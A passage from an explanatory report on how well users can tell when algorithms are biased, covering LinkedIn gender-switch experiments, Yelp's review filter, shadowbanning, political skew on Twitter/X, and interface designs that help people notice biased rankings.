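In four workshops, groups of three to five discussed a selection of the reports and wrote a joint report on one of them. Participants added knowledge that the original reporter may not have had. One group discussed an image search for "person with disability" that returned mainly wheelchairs and canes. A participant recalled searching online for a child's symptoms before the child was diagnosed with autism, and said that such results could mislead a family in the same situation. Another participant connected the fact that some disabilities aren't visible to doctors who don't believe women and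 minorities about their pain.

Groups also questioned the evidence. When one group discussed a report that a search for "pretty ear piercings" returned only pictures of white women, a participant wondered whether the pictures were a company's advertisement rather than search results. Another group, discussing YouTube recommendations that seemed to assume game developers were men, asked about the reporter's age, gender, search history and advertising settings. The reports were anonymous, so the group couldn't get this information, and without it they couldn't tell bias from personalisation. They thought of these questions only after a long discussion, when the form for the joint report prompted them.

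Google Images made the task easier than it would be elsewhere, because it shows many results side by side. Even so, participants sometimes drew opposite conclusions from one or two pictures of a minority. Some thought the results were diverse, while others thought the minority was under-represented.

DeVos and colleagues also saw signs of confirmation bias. Some participants entered a term because they expected a particular bias, then concluded with little or no evidence that they had been right. Others changed their minds. One expected "cooking" to show mostly women, found that it didn't, and said the results were fine. All of them started from stereotypes they already knew, which is a good way to find more examples of those stereotypes but is unlikely to reveal unfamiliar problems, such as a hotel score that can't fall below 2.5.

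## How often are users right when they suspect bias?

Nobody knows how often users' suspicions of bias are correct overall. Calculating a rate would require a list of every suspicion, including those people never mentioned, and a reliable verdict on each. Researchers mostly study suspicions that attracted attention, and many others go untested, including the 160 diary reports that DeVos and colleagues collected.

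A suspicion can also be partly right. If a woman says a platform is hiding her posts because of her gender, she is claiming that fewer people see them, that the ranking system is the cause, and that it would treat a man's posts differently. She may also think the company intends this. Her own statistics can confirm only the drop in views.

### Women who switched to "male" on LinkedIn

In the summer of 2025, the entrepreneurs Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans asked two men to publish the same post on LinkedIn at the same time as they did. The women had more than 154,000 followers between them and the men about 9,400, but the men's posts did much better, as Rosseinsky reports in *Do women really need to pretend they are men on LinkedIn*. Telford reports in *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* that Gallop's post reached about 800 people, less than 1% of her followers, while LinkedIn showed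 each man's post several thousand times.

Other women then made their own profiles look male and published the results. *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* (Hinchliffe, 2025) describes three of these tests, and *What women 'bro-coding' their LinkedIn profiles says about Europe's tech industry* (Sifted, 2025) describes two more.

| Person | What she changed | Period | Reported result | Source |
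|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy Ferguson | Name | 24 hours, against the previous seven days | Impressions up 818% | Hinchliffe |
| Rosie Taylor | Gender setting only | Not given | People reached up 220% | Hinchliffe |
| Megan Cornish | Gender, profile text and wording of posts | One week | Post views up 399% | Rosseinsky |
| Chelsea Ranger | Gender, but not name, pronouns or photo | Two weeks | Impressions up 914% | Sifted |
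| Kamales Lardi | Gender | A few days | Impressions up 421% | Sifted |
| Felice Ayling | Gender | About three months | Impressions more than doubled | Rosseinsky |
| Cass Cooper | Gender and, in one version, race | As little as a day | Reach fell | Telford |

Cooper, who is Black, had suspected that the white women's results would not hold for everyone. According to Telford, Cooper's reach fell drastically when she posed as a white man and even further when she posed as a Black man. Telford also reviewed hundreds of posts and comments and found both women and men whose reach hardly changed. Sifted reported that some men who switched to "female" lost engagement, while others saw little or no difference.

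Cornish's test changed the most things at once. She had ChatGPT rewrite her profile in a more "male-coded" style, replacing words like "communicator" with phrases about "driving ethical growth", and rewrite old posts that had done badly. A post that did unusually badly the first time will usually do better the second time, regardless of who publishes it or how it is written. The same problem affects the most dramatic result. Rachel Maron, co-founder of an AI company, reposted material that had received fewer than 150 impressions and got 30,717 after removing her pronouns and switching her listed gender.

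Ferguson compared one day with seven. Suppose someone posts once a week and gets 1,000 impressions that day and 100 on each of the other six. The daily average is 229, so impressions on the posting day are about 340% above average. If Ferguson published something during her 24 hours as a man, the timing of that post could account for part of her 818%.

Timing matters even when the periods match. Cornish and Lardi had both noticed their reach falling before they switched. If a woman whose posts usually reach 1,000 people a week tries the switch after a bad week of 400, a return to normal will look like a gain of 150%. The trend may also have increased their reach, since a post about changing one's gender on LinkedIn was topical that November.

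Taylor's and Ranger's tests are harder to dismiss, because neither reported changing anything except the gender setting. Ayling changed her setting over the summer, forgot about it within a day and went on writing as before, so she can't have changed her style to suit the experiment. But many other things could have changed in three months, and she called her own test "in no way scientific". She reasonably thought the pattern across many women deserved investigation.

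In the original comparison, the percentage of followers reached is weak evidence of gender bias, because a small account can easily reach a larger share of its followers than a big one. Gallop has also been on LinkedIn for 20 years, and some of her 140,000 followers may rarely visit. The men's higher totals are more striking, but they come from two men and one post.

### LinkedIn's denial

Sakshi Jain, LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, replied that its systems do not use age, race or gender to decide how visible a post is. LinkedIn also told Telford that changing the gender on a profile does not affect how content appears in search or the feed. Social Media Today quotes a fuller statement in which Jain says engineers tested some of the disputed posts and found that gender and pronouns had not influenced their distribution. The quoted statements contain no figures, so outsiders can't check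 this.

A system that doesn't use gender can still disadvantage women through proxies. LinkedIn says it uses signals such as a person's position, industry, network and activity, all of which can differ between men and women. Carol Kulik, a management scholar at the University of South Australia, told Telford that the algorithm would be sensitive to gendered language because business language is "very male". LinkedIn had recently added large language models to the system, which process text in more detail than older methods. *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that by November 2026 one of LinkedIn's models was using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to recommend posts from people a reader doesn't follow. If a profile includes "she/her", its embedding may carry that information even though nobody has labelled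 it as gender.

Readers may also react differently to a man's name or photograph, and the system learns from their reactions. Social Media Today raises this possibility but points out that some women changed only a setting that readers don't see.

The same objection applies to proxies. When Taylor changed only her gender setting, her name, job, contacts and writing stayed the same, so any proxies for her gender did too. A proxy could explain why women get less reach in general, or why Cornish's new wording helped, but not why Taylor's reach jumped. Either LinkedIn does use the gender setting, despite its denial, or something else caused the jump.

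A language model may favour women over men. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models acting as hiring managers were 14.46% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men. Choosing job candidates is a different task from ranking posts, but the result shows that tests for bias need to check which group is favoured as well as whether bias exists.

A change to the feed could also have hurt some women for reasons unrelated to gender. Saint-Jacques, a LinkedIn researcher, told Fortune (2020) that a change might help "influencers" who post a lot while hurting people with less social capital, and that the company might still make the change after weighing the trade-off.

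LinkedIn says it checks millions of posts for gender disparities. Whether a ranking system passes such a check depends on the definition of fairness, and *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, which Jain co-wrote, describes several definitions as mutually incompatible. The external audit of LinkedIn's recruiter search found women under-represented on the first page, but the feed uses a separate ranking system, so the audit doesn't show whether the feed is biased.

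Outside researchers could examine the feed without seeing anyone's private data. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) describes an audit in which LinkedIn let researchers in the United States and Britain run queries on 70 million feed events. LinkedIn kept the raw records and added random noise to the answers to protect individuals. The queries were about industries and job advertisements. Researchers could use a similar arrangement to compare the reach of men and women who have similar jobs, networks and posting habits.

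No controlled test of the profile switch seems to have appeared in 2026. Hite (2026), in *Manning up on LinkedIn*, tried it herself, but she also asked ChatGPT to make her writing sound masculine. She compared two different posts, one after six months and the other after one week, and concluded that she didn't have enough data. A new test would not show whether the women were right in 2025, because LinkedIn has since replaced the system. The company described its rebuilt feed on 12 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU-powered ranking*.

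### A thousand people try the switch

Even if changing the setting did nothing, the trend would have produced striking results. Suppose a person's reach has a 10% chance of at least doubling from one week to the next. If 1,000 women change the setting, about 100 will see their reach at least double, and each could honestly post a remarkable result.

The other 900 have less reason to post. Suppose 80 of the 100 publish their results but only 45 of the 900 do. To someone who reads all 125 posts, the switch will appear to have worked for 64% of the women, although it had no effect on anyone. Reading more posts doesn't help, because the other results are never published. Cooper had a reason to publish a fall, since she had expected results to differ from person to person.

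These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many people really tried the switch. The example also explains doublings better than gains of 800% or 900%. If chance doubles reach only 10% of the time, it should hardly ever multiply it by nine. But posts occasionally go viral, and a single viral post can dominate a person's figures for a week or two. Still, the largest gains can't simply measure how much LinkedIn favors men, because if being male multiplied reach by nine, women who switched would rarely have reported no change.

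### A test that users could run

A better test would sign up participants before any of them switched and publish everyone's results, including those of people who dropped out.

Each woman would write two posts on the same subject, in the same format and of about the same length. She would schedule them for the same hour, a week apart. One coin toss would decide which post went first, and another would decide which week her gender setting was "male". She would change the setting a few days before each post, to give the system time to register it, and leave the rest of her profile alone. To avoid promoting one post more than the other, she would not reply to comments for 48 hours after each post, and would then record its impressions.

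Random assignment matters because it means that whether a woman switches doesn't depend on whether she has had a bad week. Some women would switch to "male" at a low point and others at a high point, and these differences would even out over many participants. Experiments like this are possible on a live platform. The University of Michigan's *Can a tweet become a job offer?* (2026) describes one that used random assignment and found that promotion by senior scholars brought more attention to the work of early-career scholars.

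The group would compare ratios instead of raw impressions, so that one woman with a huge following didn't decide the result. It is convenient to count in doublings, where twice the reach is +1 and half the reach is −1. If chance doubles reach 10% of the time, and these ratios follow a bell curve, their standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) is about 0.78 doublings. A real gain of 20% is 0.26 doublings. With the same 5% test and 80% power as in the earlier calculation for counting posts, the number of women needed is about

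n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.78² / 0.26² ≈ 70

Detecting a 10% gain would take about 250 women. If the switch tripled reach, as Taylor's figure suggests, a dozen would probably be enough. Viral posts would increase both numbers, but the group could limit the posts' influence by agreeing beforehand to compare medians.

This version tests only the setting. Pronouns, names and writing style each need a separate comparison. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) does this with CVs, for example by swapping only the pronouns after a name. On LinkedIn, a woman could show her pronouns one week and hide them the next. If that changed her reach, the cause could be the ranking system or her readers, and she would need LinkedIn's data to tell which.

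### Yelp's advertising calls

Some owners of restaurants and other businesses believe that the review site Yelp punishes them for not buying advertising. Yelp's software assesses which reviews are trustworthy and moves the rest to a separate page of "not recommended" reviews, which don't count towards a business's rating. Owners have reported that long-standing good reviews disappeared soon after Yelp called to sell them advertising and they refused. Some said that bad reviews the software had filtered out came back.

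*User Attitudes towards Algorithmic Opacity and Transparency in Online Reviewing Platforms* (Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2019) cites nearly 700 complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, that accuse Yelp of manipulating its review filter to sell advertising. Yelp denies this and says it keeps the filter's workings secret to stop people gaming it. Courts have dismissed the lawsuits over this claim.

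Those dismissals are weaker evidence for Yelp than they seem. In the best-known case, a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that businesses had no prior right to have good reviews on Yelp, so withholding them to sell advertising would at most be hard bargaining. A judge can dismiss a case on that ground without deciding whether Yelp withheld any reviews to sell advertising.

The owners' evidence is weak too. If 10,000 businesses refuse to buy advertising when Yelp calls, and 5% of all businesses lose a good review in any given two weeks, 500 of those that refused will lose one within two weeks of the call even if refusing has no effect, and their owners will see it as retaliation. A proper test would compare how often good reviews disappeared from businesses that refused, those that accepted and those that Yelp hadn't called. Eslami and colleagues were studying what users believed about the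 filter, so they didn't set out to run this test.

A study of 458 forum posts by 242 Yelp users and interviews with 15 more people found that opinions of Yelp's review filter depended on how involved people were with Yelp and what they stood to gain. Across both groups, 60 people questioned how the filter worked and 23 defended how it worked. People were almost evenly split on whether it should exist, with 33 questioning it and 32 defending it. But 24 people objected to Yelp hiding the filter from users, and nobody defended that.

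Those 24 were right that Yelp conceals its filtering from the people it affects. A logged-in reviewer sees her own filtered review among the recommended ones, while everyone else finds it on the separate page. She can check this by logging out. The claim about advertising remains unproven.

### Shadowbanning

Yelp's treatment of filtered reviews is close to what people mean by shadowbanning, but a reviewer can detect it with a simple test. On a social feed, people who post usually have only their falling reach and a folk theory to explain it. Lardi first assumed that LinkedIn had shadowbanned her for publicly criticising tech billionaires. A few months later she was testing whether the reason was her gender. Either theory could explain the drop in her reach, as could many others.

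Platforms' denials often depend on a narrow definition. In 2018 Twitter said that it did not shadowban anyone, by which it meant making posts invisible to everyone except their author. It acknowledged in the same statement that it ranked some accounts lower if they seemed to be acting in bad faith. In December 2022 journalists published internal documents showing labels such as "Do Not Amplify", which staff could use to limit an account's reach without telling its owner. Followers could still find the posts, so Twitter's denial was technically consistent with the documents, but users who suspected a hidden limit on their reach were right. The documents don't show that Twitter favoured one party, because the journalists chose which accounts to publish, several of them conservative, and didn't report how often Twitter used the labels on each side for similar behaviour.

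Leaked documents have also confirmed suspicions about TikTok. In 2019 and 2020 journalists published moderation rules that required staff to restrict the reach of videos by disabled people and to keep people they considered ugly or poor out of recommendations. TikTok described the limits on disabled users as an early, blunt attempt to prevent bullying. The documents show unequal treatment of particular groups as well as hidden demotion.

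In July 2024, an Amsterdam court ruled against X in a case brought by the Dutch researcher Danny Mekić, who had noticed that people were having trouble finding his account in searches. X had restricted the account after its software wrongly linked one of his posts, which criticised an EU proposal on child-abuse material, to child sexual exploitation. The court found that X had failed to give him the proper explanation that EU law requires. Mekić was right about the restriction. X attributed it to the software's mistake, though someone in his position could easily have concluded that X was punishing him for the criticism.

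A fault can also affect an account's reach without anyone restricting it. In July 2026, MediaPost's *X* (2026) reported that X had fixed a problem in its algorithm that may have filled people's feeds with accounts they didn't follow. If so, users may have lost some of their followers' attention and reasonably suspected a shadowban.

In January 2026, soon after a new joint venture took over TikTok's American business, users made similar complaints that videos critical of the Trump administration were getting few or no views. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre. That would explain the missing views if cooking and sports videos from the same hours had also stalled, but not if only political videos had. The recordings by Ibrahim and Girmay can't show which happened, because they began in April.

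These cases prove that platforms sometimes limit accounts secretly and deny it or fail to explain it. They are weak evidence of how likely a particular creator with a disappointing month is to be right to suspect bias, because leaks and court cases tend to become known when they reveal something.

### Political bias on Twitter and X

American conservatives have long accused social media companies of suppressing them. *When do we care about political neutrality?* recounts an episode from May 2016, when a former Facebook worker claimed that staff routinely kept conservative stories out of the site's "trending" section. Facebook denied it and reported within two weeks that it had investigated and found no evidence of bias, but it still changed the section to rely less on human judgement.

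Huszár and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking algorithm amplified Republican members of Congress more than Democratic ones, according to *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*. This contradicts the claim that Twitter's ranking held back conservatives in general. It doesn't refute every conservative complaint, because a platform can promote a party's politicians in the feed and still remove more accounts belonging to that party's supporters.

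The direction of the skew can also depend on the user. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that the algorithm made far-left friends 21.8% more visible to 51 far-left participants. It also appeared to make right-leaning accounts 11.2% less visible to them, although the margin of error included no change. These users could reasonably say that Twitter favoured the left in their own feeds.

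What people see also depends on whom they follow. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* used automated accounts with no political preferences. Those that began by following right-leaning sources continued to see conservative material, while those that began with left-leaning sources tended to drift towards the centre. A left-leaning user could therefore notice more conservative posts over time and blame the ranking system for a change that came partly from the accounts in her network.

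Users on both sides may also be reacting to hostile posts in their feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The algorithm amplified partisan posts and posts hostile to the other side by 0.24 standard deviations each, and angry posts by 0.47. The first two effects held for both left- and right-leaning users. A feed like this could easily seem biased to people on both sides without favouring either party.

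The strongest evidence for a partisan skew is the 2023 experiment on X reported by Gauthier and colleagues, in which the algorithmic feed boosted conservative posts much more than liberal ones. People who switched to that feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Users who suspected in 2023 that X was promoting conservative content were therefore right about the average American feed in the experiment, though the results don't show that X intended it.

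An earlier experiment might have led people to dismiss those users. Bocconi University's *Does X's algorithm push politics right?* recounts that during the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta turned off Facebook's algorithm for some users and found no measurable effect on their political attitudes. On X, switching the algorithm off didn't change people's views either, but switching it on did. A study that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss the influence the algorithm has already had.

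Proof that a system treats two political groups differently isn't proof of bias, because the groups may behave differently. Suppose a filter removes 90% of spam and mistakenly removes 1% of ordinary posts, regardless of who wrote them. If 10% of one group's posts are spam and only 2% of the other's are, the filter removes 9.9% of the first group's posts and 2.8% of the second's. The first group loses posts about 3.6 times as often, although the filter applies the same standard to everyone.

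Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues reported in 2024 that, after the 2020 election, Twitter was 4.4 times as likely to suspend accounts that had shared pro-Trump hashtags as accounts that had shared pro-Biden ones. The pro-Trump accounts had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the quality, so a neutral rule against misinformation would have led to more suspensions among them. The researchers couldn't see why Twitter suspended each account, so they couldn't rule out that political bias added to the difference.

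An auditor would separate the two explanations by comparing people from each side who had posted similar material. In the spam example, ordinary posts from both groups disappear at the same 1% rate. If one side's ordinary posts disappeared at 3%, its members would have good evidence of bias. If X's conservative skew was only a by-product of ranking by engagement, the feed also applied the same rule to both sides, though people can still argue that replies are a bad reason to promote a post.

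## Which changes to an interface help people notice bias?

The women who changed their gender on LinkedIn had only their own statistics as evidence, but an interface can give users more. Designers have tried warnings, side-by-side comparisons, explanations and advice that appears while someone is typing. Such features can help people notice a bias without helping them resist it, or help them resist it without noticing it. In the 2015 election experiments, people who noticed the skewed ranking still shifted towards the candidate it favoured.

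### Warnings above the results

In their 2017 replication of those experiments, Epstein and colleagues also tested two kinds of warning. Shortly before Britain's 2015 general election, they had people, mostly Americans, choose between David Cameron and Ed Miliband before and after using a mock search engine with 30 results. Each of three experiments had 1,200 participants. A third saw the pages most favourable to Cameron first, a third saw those most favourable to Miliband first, and the rest saw a list that alternated between the candidates.

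The first experiment had no warning. In the second, a banner above the skewed results showed a caution symbol and named the candidate the results favoured. The third kept the banner and added a mark beside each result to show which candidate that page favoured. As in 2015, participants counted as having noticed the bias only if they complained about it afterwards.

| What participants saw | Noticed the bias | Increase in the favoured candidate's supporters | Same increase in percentage points | Increase among those who noticed | Increase among those who didn't |
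|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 8.1% | 39.0% | 19.1 | 67.9% | 36.8% |
| Banner | 21.5% | 22.1% | 11.0 | 16.7% | 23.6% |
| Banner and marks | 23.4% | 13.8% | 6.5 | 15.9% | 13.3% |

The banner helped more people notice the bias and reduced the shift. Adding the marks didn't significantly change how many people noticed, but it cut the remaining shift by more than a third. Even among people who didn't mention bias, the increase in support fell from 36.8% with no warning to 13.3% with the banner and marks. The marks probably worked by changing what people read. They showed that the list switched to the other candidate at the 16th result, and participants spent more time on the results there and clicked on them more often.

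Participants also noticed the bias more often than these figures suggest. In the second experiment, everyone with a skewed list had a banner about the bias on the screen, yet only about a fifth reported the bias. Some may have missed the banner, and others may have seen no need to tell the researchers what it said.

Without a warning, people who noticed the bias shifted significantly further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the people who noticed took the bias as a recommendation, reasoning that a candidate must be good if even the search engine favoured him. If so, noticing bias protects people only when they also see it as a reason for distrust, and a caution symbol encourages them to see it that way.

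Only alternating the results removed the effect completely. Of the 400 people who saw an alternating list without a warning, 91 still changed their vote, but 52 moved to Miliband and 39 to Cameron. Alternation removes the bias rather than helping people notice it. It suits a contest between two candidates with similar numbers of good pages, but in a search about vaccine safety it could give half the list to misinformation.

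Four people rated how far each page in the experiments favoured either candidate. A real warning system would need software that could do this for any search, and the task is hard even for people. Epstein and colleagues cite research in which trained coders identified biased language with less than 60% accuracy.

A search company also has little reason to install such a banner. If it could detect a skew well enough to warn people, it could correct the ranking instead, and by showing the banner it would be admitting that its results were skewed. Epstein and colleagues therefore propose a browser extension, which wouldn't need the company's cooperation. They deliberately used very one-sided pages and tested a single search, so they don't know how well warnings would work against subtler bias, or whether the protection would last into later searches without a warning.

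### Labels on individual results

A label can show the viewpoint of each search result without evaluating the ranking. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (Wu, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 203 people who had strong opinions about atheism, school uniforms or intellectual property rights. One group saw ordinary results, a second saw results that software had labelled "against", "neutral" or "in favor", and a third saw these labels along with the words that had most influenced each one. For half the participants, the top four results all opposed their opinion, and for the rest, they were neutral.

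The researchers measured the variety of viewpoints that people clicked on, using the Shannon index:

variety = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of a person's clicks that went to each viewpoint, and a viewpoint with no clicks adds nothing to the index. The index is 0 if every click went to one viewpoint and about 1.1 if the clicks were evenly divided. Labels increased the variety of viewpoints people clicked on, and highlighting the influential words made no significant further difference. On the balanced lists, the average index rose from 0.24 without labels to 0.55 with them.

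That increase isn't necessarily an improvement. People who saw no labels clicked on more neutral pages, some of which gave equal space to both sides. Someone who read four such pages could learn a lot about both sides and still score 0. Wu and colleagues also found no evidence that labels made people's clicks depend less on the ranking or affected how much their opinions changed. One participant complained that results against atheism had been "promoted to the top", but the researchers had told everyone that the results might be biased.

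*Navigating the Thin Line* (2024) describes a later experiment with viewpoint labels and two levels of ranking bias. People who saw the biased results tended to read more material that opposed their views. A skewed list can lead opinionated people to read more widely, so a narrow range of clicks is a poor sign of a biased ranking.

Wu and colleagues trained their software on labels from experts, so the experts' judgement determined what counted as neutral. The software scored 0.72 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken labels, but participants saw only correctly labelled results, so the experiment didn't test the effect of wrong labels. A company may find such labels easier to accept than a banner, because they describe other people's pages and don't criticise the company's ranking. When Epstein and colleagues wrote in 2017, Google and Facebook had begun adding fact-checking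 labels somewhat like the marks in the Epstein team's third experiment.

### When the warning is wrong

A mistaken warning can reduce the number of people who read a provider's content. In *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics*, Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024) tested warnings about readers' own confirmation bias, the tendency to prefer information that fits what one already believes. They put the warnings on search results that agreed with a participant's opinion. In some versions, they also hid the result until the participant clicked a button.

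In the first experiment, with 282 people, hiding results behind a warning reduced clicks on them. The second, with 307 people, tested the warning with and without hiding the results, and also applied each version to randomly chosen results. A warning alone reduced clicks on results that matched the participant's views, but not on random ones, which suggests that people considered whether the warning applied. Hiding results behind a warning reduced clicks even on random ones. Rieger and colleagues conclude that hiding results risks manipulating people instead of guiding them, and recommend designs that leave the choice to the reader. If a platform hid a page by mistake, the publisher would lose readers who had no good reason to avoid it.

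Even fairly accurate software could give more false warnings than correct ones. Suppose a browser extension flags 90% of biased rankings and 10% of fair ones, and that 50 of every 1,000 searches return a biased ranking. It will flag 45 of the biased rankings and 95 of the 950 fair ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings will be wrong. People might then ignore all the warnings or start distrusting fair results.

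Resisting influence is useful only if the influence is misleading, and an unjustified warning can also make people reject accurate information. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which short messages implied that ChatGPT was biased towards the party a participant opposed. People then argued back more, and the chatbot was 28% less effective at correcting their mistaken beliefs than after a neutral message, although the researchers had instructed it to stay truthful.

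*Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) compared several ways of showing bias in written statements. Some led people to mark more words as biased, which increased the overlap with experts' markings but didn't clearly improve people's ability to tell biased words from unbiased ones. People who mark more words will tend to catch more of the biased ones even if they choose at random. The most effective designs either highlighted the biased words themselves or put the amount of bias in a context that people could interpret. Tests of interfaces for detecting biased rankings should include fair lists too, because otherwise a design that makes people suspicious of every list would appear to work.

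### Comparing a feed with what it leaves out

A comparison can show people what a platform has done and let them judge it for themselves. FeedVis, a tool for Facebook users, showed everything a user's friends had posted in the left column and only the posts Facebook had selected for her News Feed in the right. Selected posts had a blue background in both columns, so the white posts on the left were the ones Facebook had left out. Another view sorted friends by how often their posts appeared.

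Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, tried the tool with 40 people in and around Champaign, Illinois. Beforehand, 25 of them (62.5%) didn't know that Facebook filtered the feed. Many were surprised by how long the left column was. Some had taken a friend's silence personally or assumed the friend had stopped posting, when Facebook hadn't shown them the posts. According to Social Science Space, the sessions took place in 2013, so the 62.5% is a poor guide to how many people are unaware of filtering now.

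People were angry when they first noticed the filter, but many calmed down after looking more closely. Some of the hidden posts were birthday greetings and exchanges between friends that had nothing to do with the participant. When allowed to rearrange the posts, participants moved an average of only 17% between "shown" and "hidden". Of the 40 participants, 21 came to appreciate the filtering. They disagreed more with Facebook's choice of people, moving 43% of their friends to a different category.

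Two to six months later, 30 participants answered a follow-up email, and 25 of them said they had changed how they used Facebook. Some switched to the chronological feed, and others "liked" posts more selectively because they thought this would affect what they saw. The tool therefore led people to act as well as notice. But participants reported these changes themselves, and Eslami and colleagues didn't check whether the new habits produced the feeds people wanted.

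FeedVis showed people that Facebook was filtering their feeds, but not whether the filtering was biased. A user who suspected that Facebook hid women's posts would still have had to sort her friends by gender and count enough posts to rule out chance. Comparing filtered and unfiltered feeds also works less well when the feed recommends posts from strangers. The unfiltered alternative to X's "For You" feed, for example, would be every post on X, which is too many for anyone to read.

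Facebook would have had reasons both for and against offering such a tool. Of the 30 people who answered the follow-up, 24 were at least as satisfied with their feeds as before, but six were less satisfied, and one participant stopped using Facebook. FeedVis collected its data through Facebook's programming interface, so Facebook could have disabled the tool by restricting access.

A simpler feature, Facebook's statistics on how many people each post had reached, may have revealed the filtering to people who ran a page or group. All seven of them already knew about the filtering, and they said the statistics had made them suspect it. Participants who had been on Facebook for longer were no more likely to know. Seven people are too few to prove that the statistics made the difference, but platforms already have a reason to give providers these figures.

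### One search in several countries

Ochigame and Ye (2021) describe Search Atlas, an interface that runs one query on versions of Google for different countries and languages and displays three sets of results together. According to ArnoldIT's *Search Atlas Demonstrates Google Search Bias by Location* (2021), image results for "Tiananmen Square" in Britain and Singapore showed the Chinese government's crackdown on protesters. The Living Library explains that other versions could give more prominence to the square as a tourist attraction. Vice's *This Tool Shows How Google Changes Its Search Results Around the World* gives a related example from Google Maps, which drew a solid border around Kashmir for users in India but a dotted one near Pakistan for users elsewhere.

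These examples give users a comparison they could hardly make from one location, but they don't measure how well people use it. A difference between countries isn't necessarily a bias. Someone searching for an emergency telephone number should get a different answer in Kenya than in the United States. Search Atlas leaves users to judge which differences are biases, so a person who assumes that results should be the same everywhere will mistake many legitimate differences for bias. The tool can also fail to reveal a bias that all the countries share. If Google showed mostly men for "CEO" in all three, the columns would look alike and might even reassure the user.

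Gizmodo quotes Ochigame as saying that any attempt to measure relevance "necessarily encodes moral and political priorities". A search company that presents its results as neutral has little reason to display evidence that they aren't. Search Atlas collects the results with another company's software, so it doesn't need Google's help. That keeps the comparison independent, but someone must keep the collection running, and users have to visit a separate website.

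### Explanations and group totals

Many platforms offer a "why am I seeing this" notice, which might list an account the reader follows or the area where she lives. The notice can help her correct a mistaken interest or mute a topic, but because it covers only one person and one item, it can't show that men see a job advertisement more often than women. When Ali and colleagues advertised lumber jobs to men and women alike, Facebook delivered some of the ads mostly to men. A notice listing the advertiser's choices would have been accurate without revealing the skew. An accurate explanation can therefore give people more confidence in a biased system.

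A display of group totals gives users a comparison they otherwise lack. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested FairAware, a dashboard that shows how a recommender system distributes job suggestions among groups of job seekers. Users can choose a characteristic, such as age, and see four fairness measures for each group, along with an overall score. One measure compares a group's chance of getting a suggestion with the average. Another estimates how many suggestions would change if only a trait such as gender were different. The researchers used 10,000 invented candidates and built in biases by age, gender and language fluency so they could check users' answers.

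The participants were 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. After a tutorial, they chose a characteristic and named the group that suffered the most bias. Forty-two of the 70 were right, 14 were wrong, and 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women". Human-resources employees did no better than job seekers. Time spent was the only measure of how people approached the task that predicted success, and those who spent longer were more likely to be right.

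The dashboard therefore revealed bias to most participants, but they could find it without understanding the measures because the dashboard displayed the worst scores prominently. On a separate test of understanding, the median score rose only from 39.6% before the tasks to 43.2% afterwards. How well people thought they understood the dashboard correlated weakly with their test scores (0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and more strongly with how familiar they already were with fairness measures (0.51). A confident user who misreads a fairness score could approve a biased system or condemn a fair one. The researchers didn't measure trust in the recommender, which is different from confidence in understanding the dashboard.

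More information doesn't automatically produce more trust. In the Glasgow workshops run by Rezk and colleagues, it led people to question the ranking.

FairAware lets users set the weight of each of the four measures in the overall score. This gives them some say in what fairness means, but two people with different weights could correctly name different groups as the worst off, so Verheyden and colleagues had to record each person's weights to mark their answers. If a company set the weights, it could choose ones that made its own system look fair.

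The dashboard also withholds results for very small groups, where chance could easily produce a gap. This prevents some false alarms but leaves people in small minorities without evidence when they may need it most. FairAware also ignores a vacancy's position in the list. It records only whether the system suggested the vacancy, so it would miss a system that showed men and women the same jobs but put the best-paid ones lower on women's lists. A display for a ranking system would also need to show each group's exposure.

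Employers may have a legal reason to use such a tool, because the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including some used in hiring. Verheyden and colleagues warn that a quick look by a confident user isn't meaningful oversight. They suggest adding short questions to check whether users understand the scores. A job board has less reason to show the totals to job seekers, who could use them in a complaint.

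### Coaching while people type

A system can also encourage users to consider bias before it produces anything. Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI image generator and 344 people. Some received advice on making their requests more inclusive, others on adding detail, and the rest received none. If someone asked for beautiful girls in a forest, the advice on inclusiveness warned that the request tied female beauty to physical appearance and suggested "enchanting individuals in a forest" instead.

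People who received the inclusive advice reported more awareness of algorithmic bias than those who received none. They were also more confident than either of the other groups that they could write an effective request. But both kinds of advice made the system more frustrating. Some participants resented what felt like "a slap on the wrist", and others complained that the tool criticised their wording but still produced a biased picture.

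The researchers asked participants about their awareness of bias after the tool had told them that such bias exists, so these results don't show that people became better at detecting it. A person can agree that bias exists and still miss a stereotype in the next image. A stronger test would show both groups a mixture of stereotyped and ordinary images with no advice on the screen. *Prompt Coaching for Inclusiveness* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Penn State article, also reports that the advice indirectly increased trust in the system by making people think more about their requests. Participants felt better able to judge how much trust the system deserved, but that feeling could be wrong, as it was for some FairAware users.

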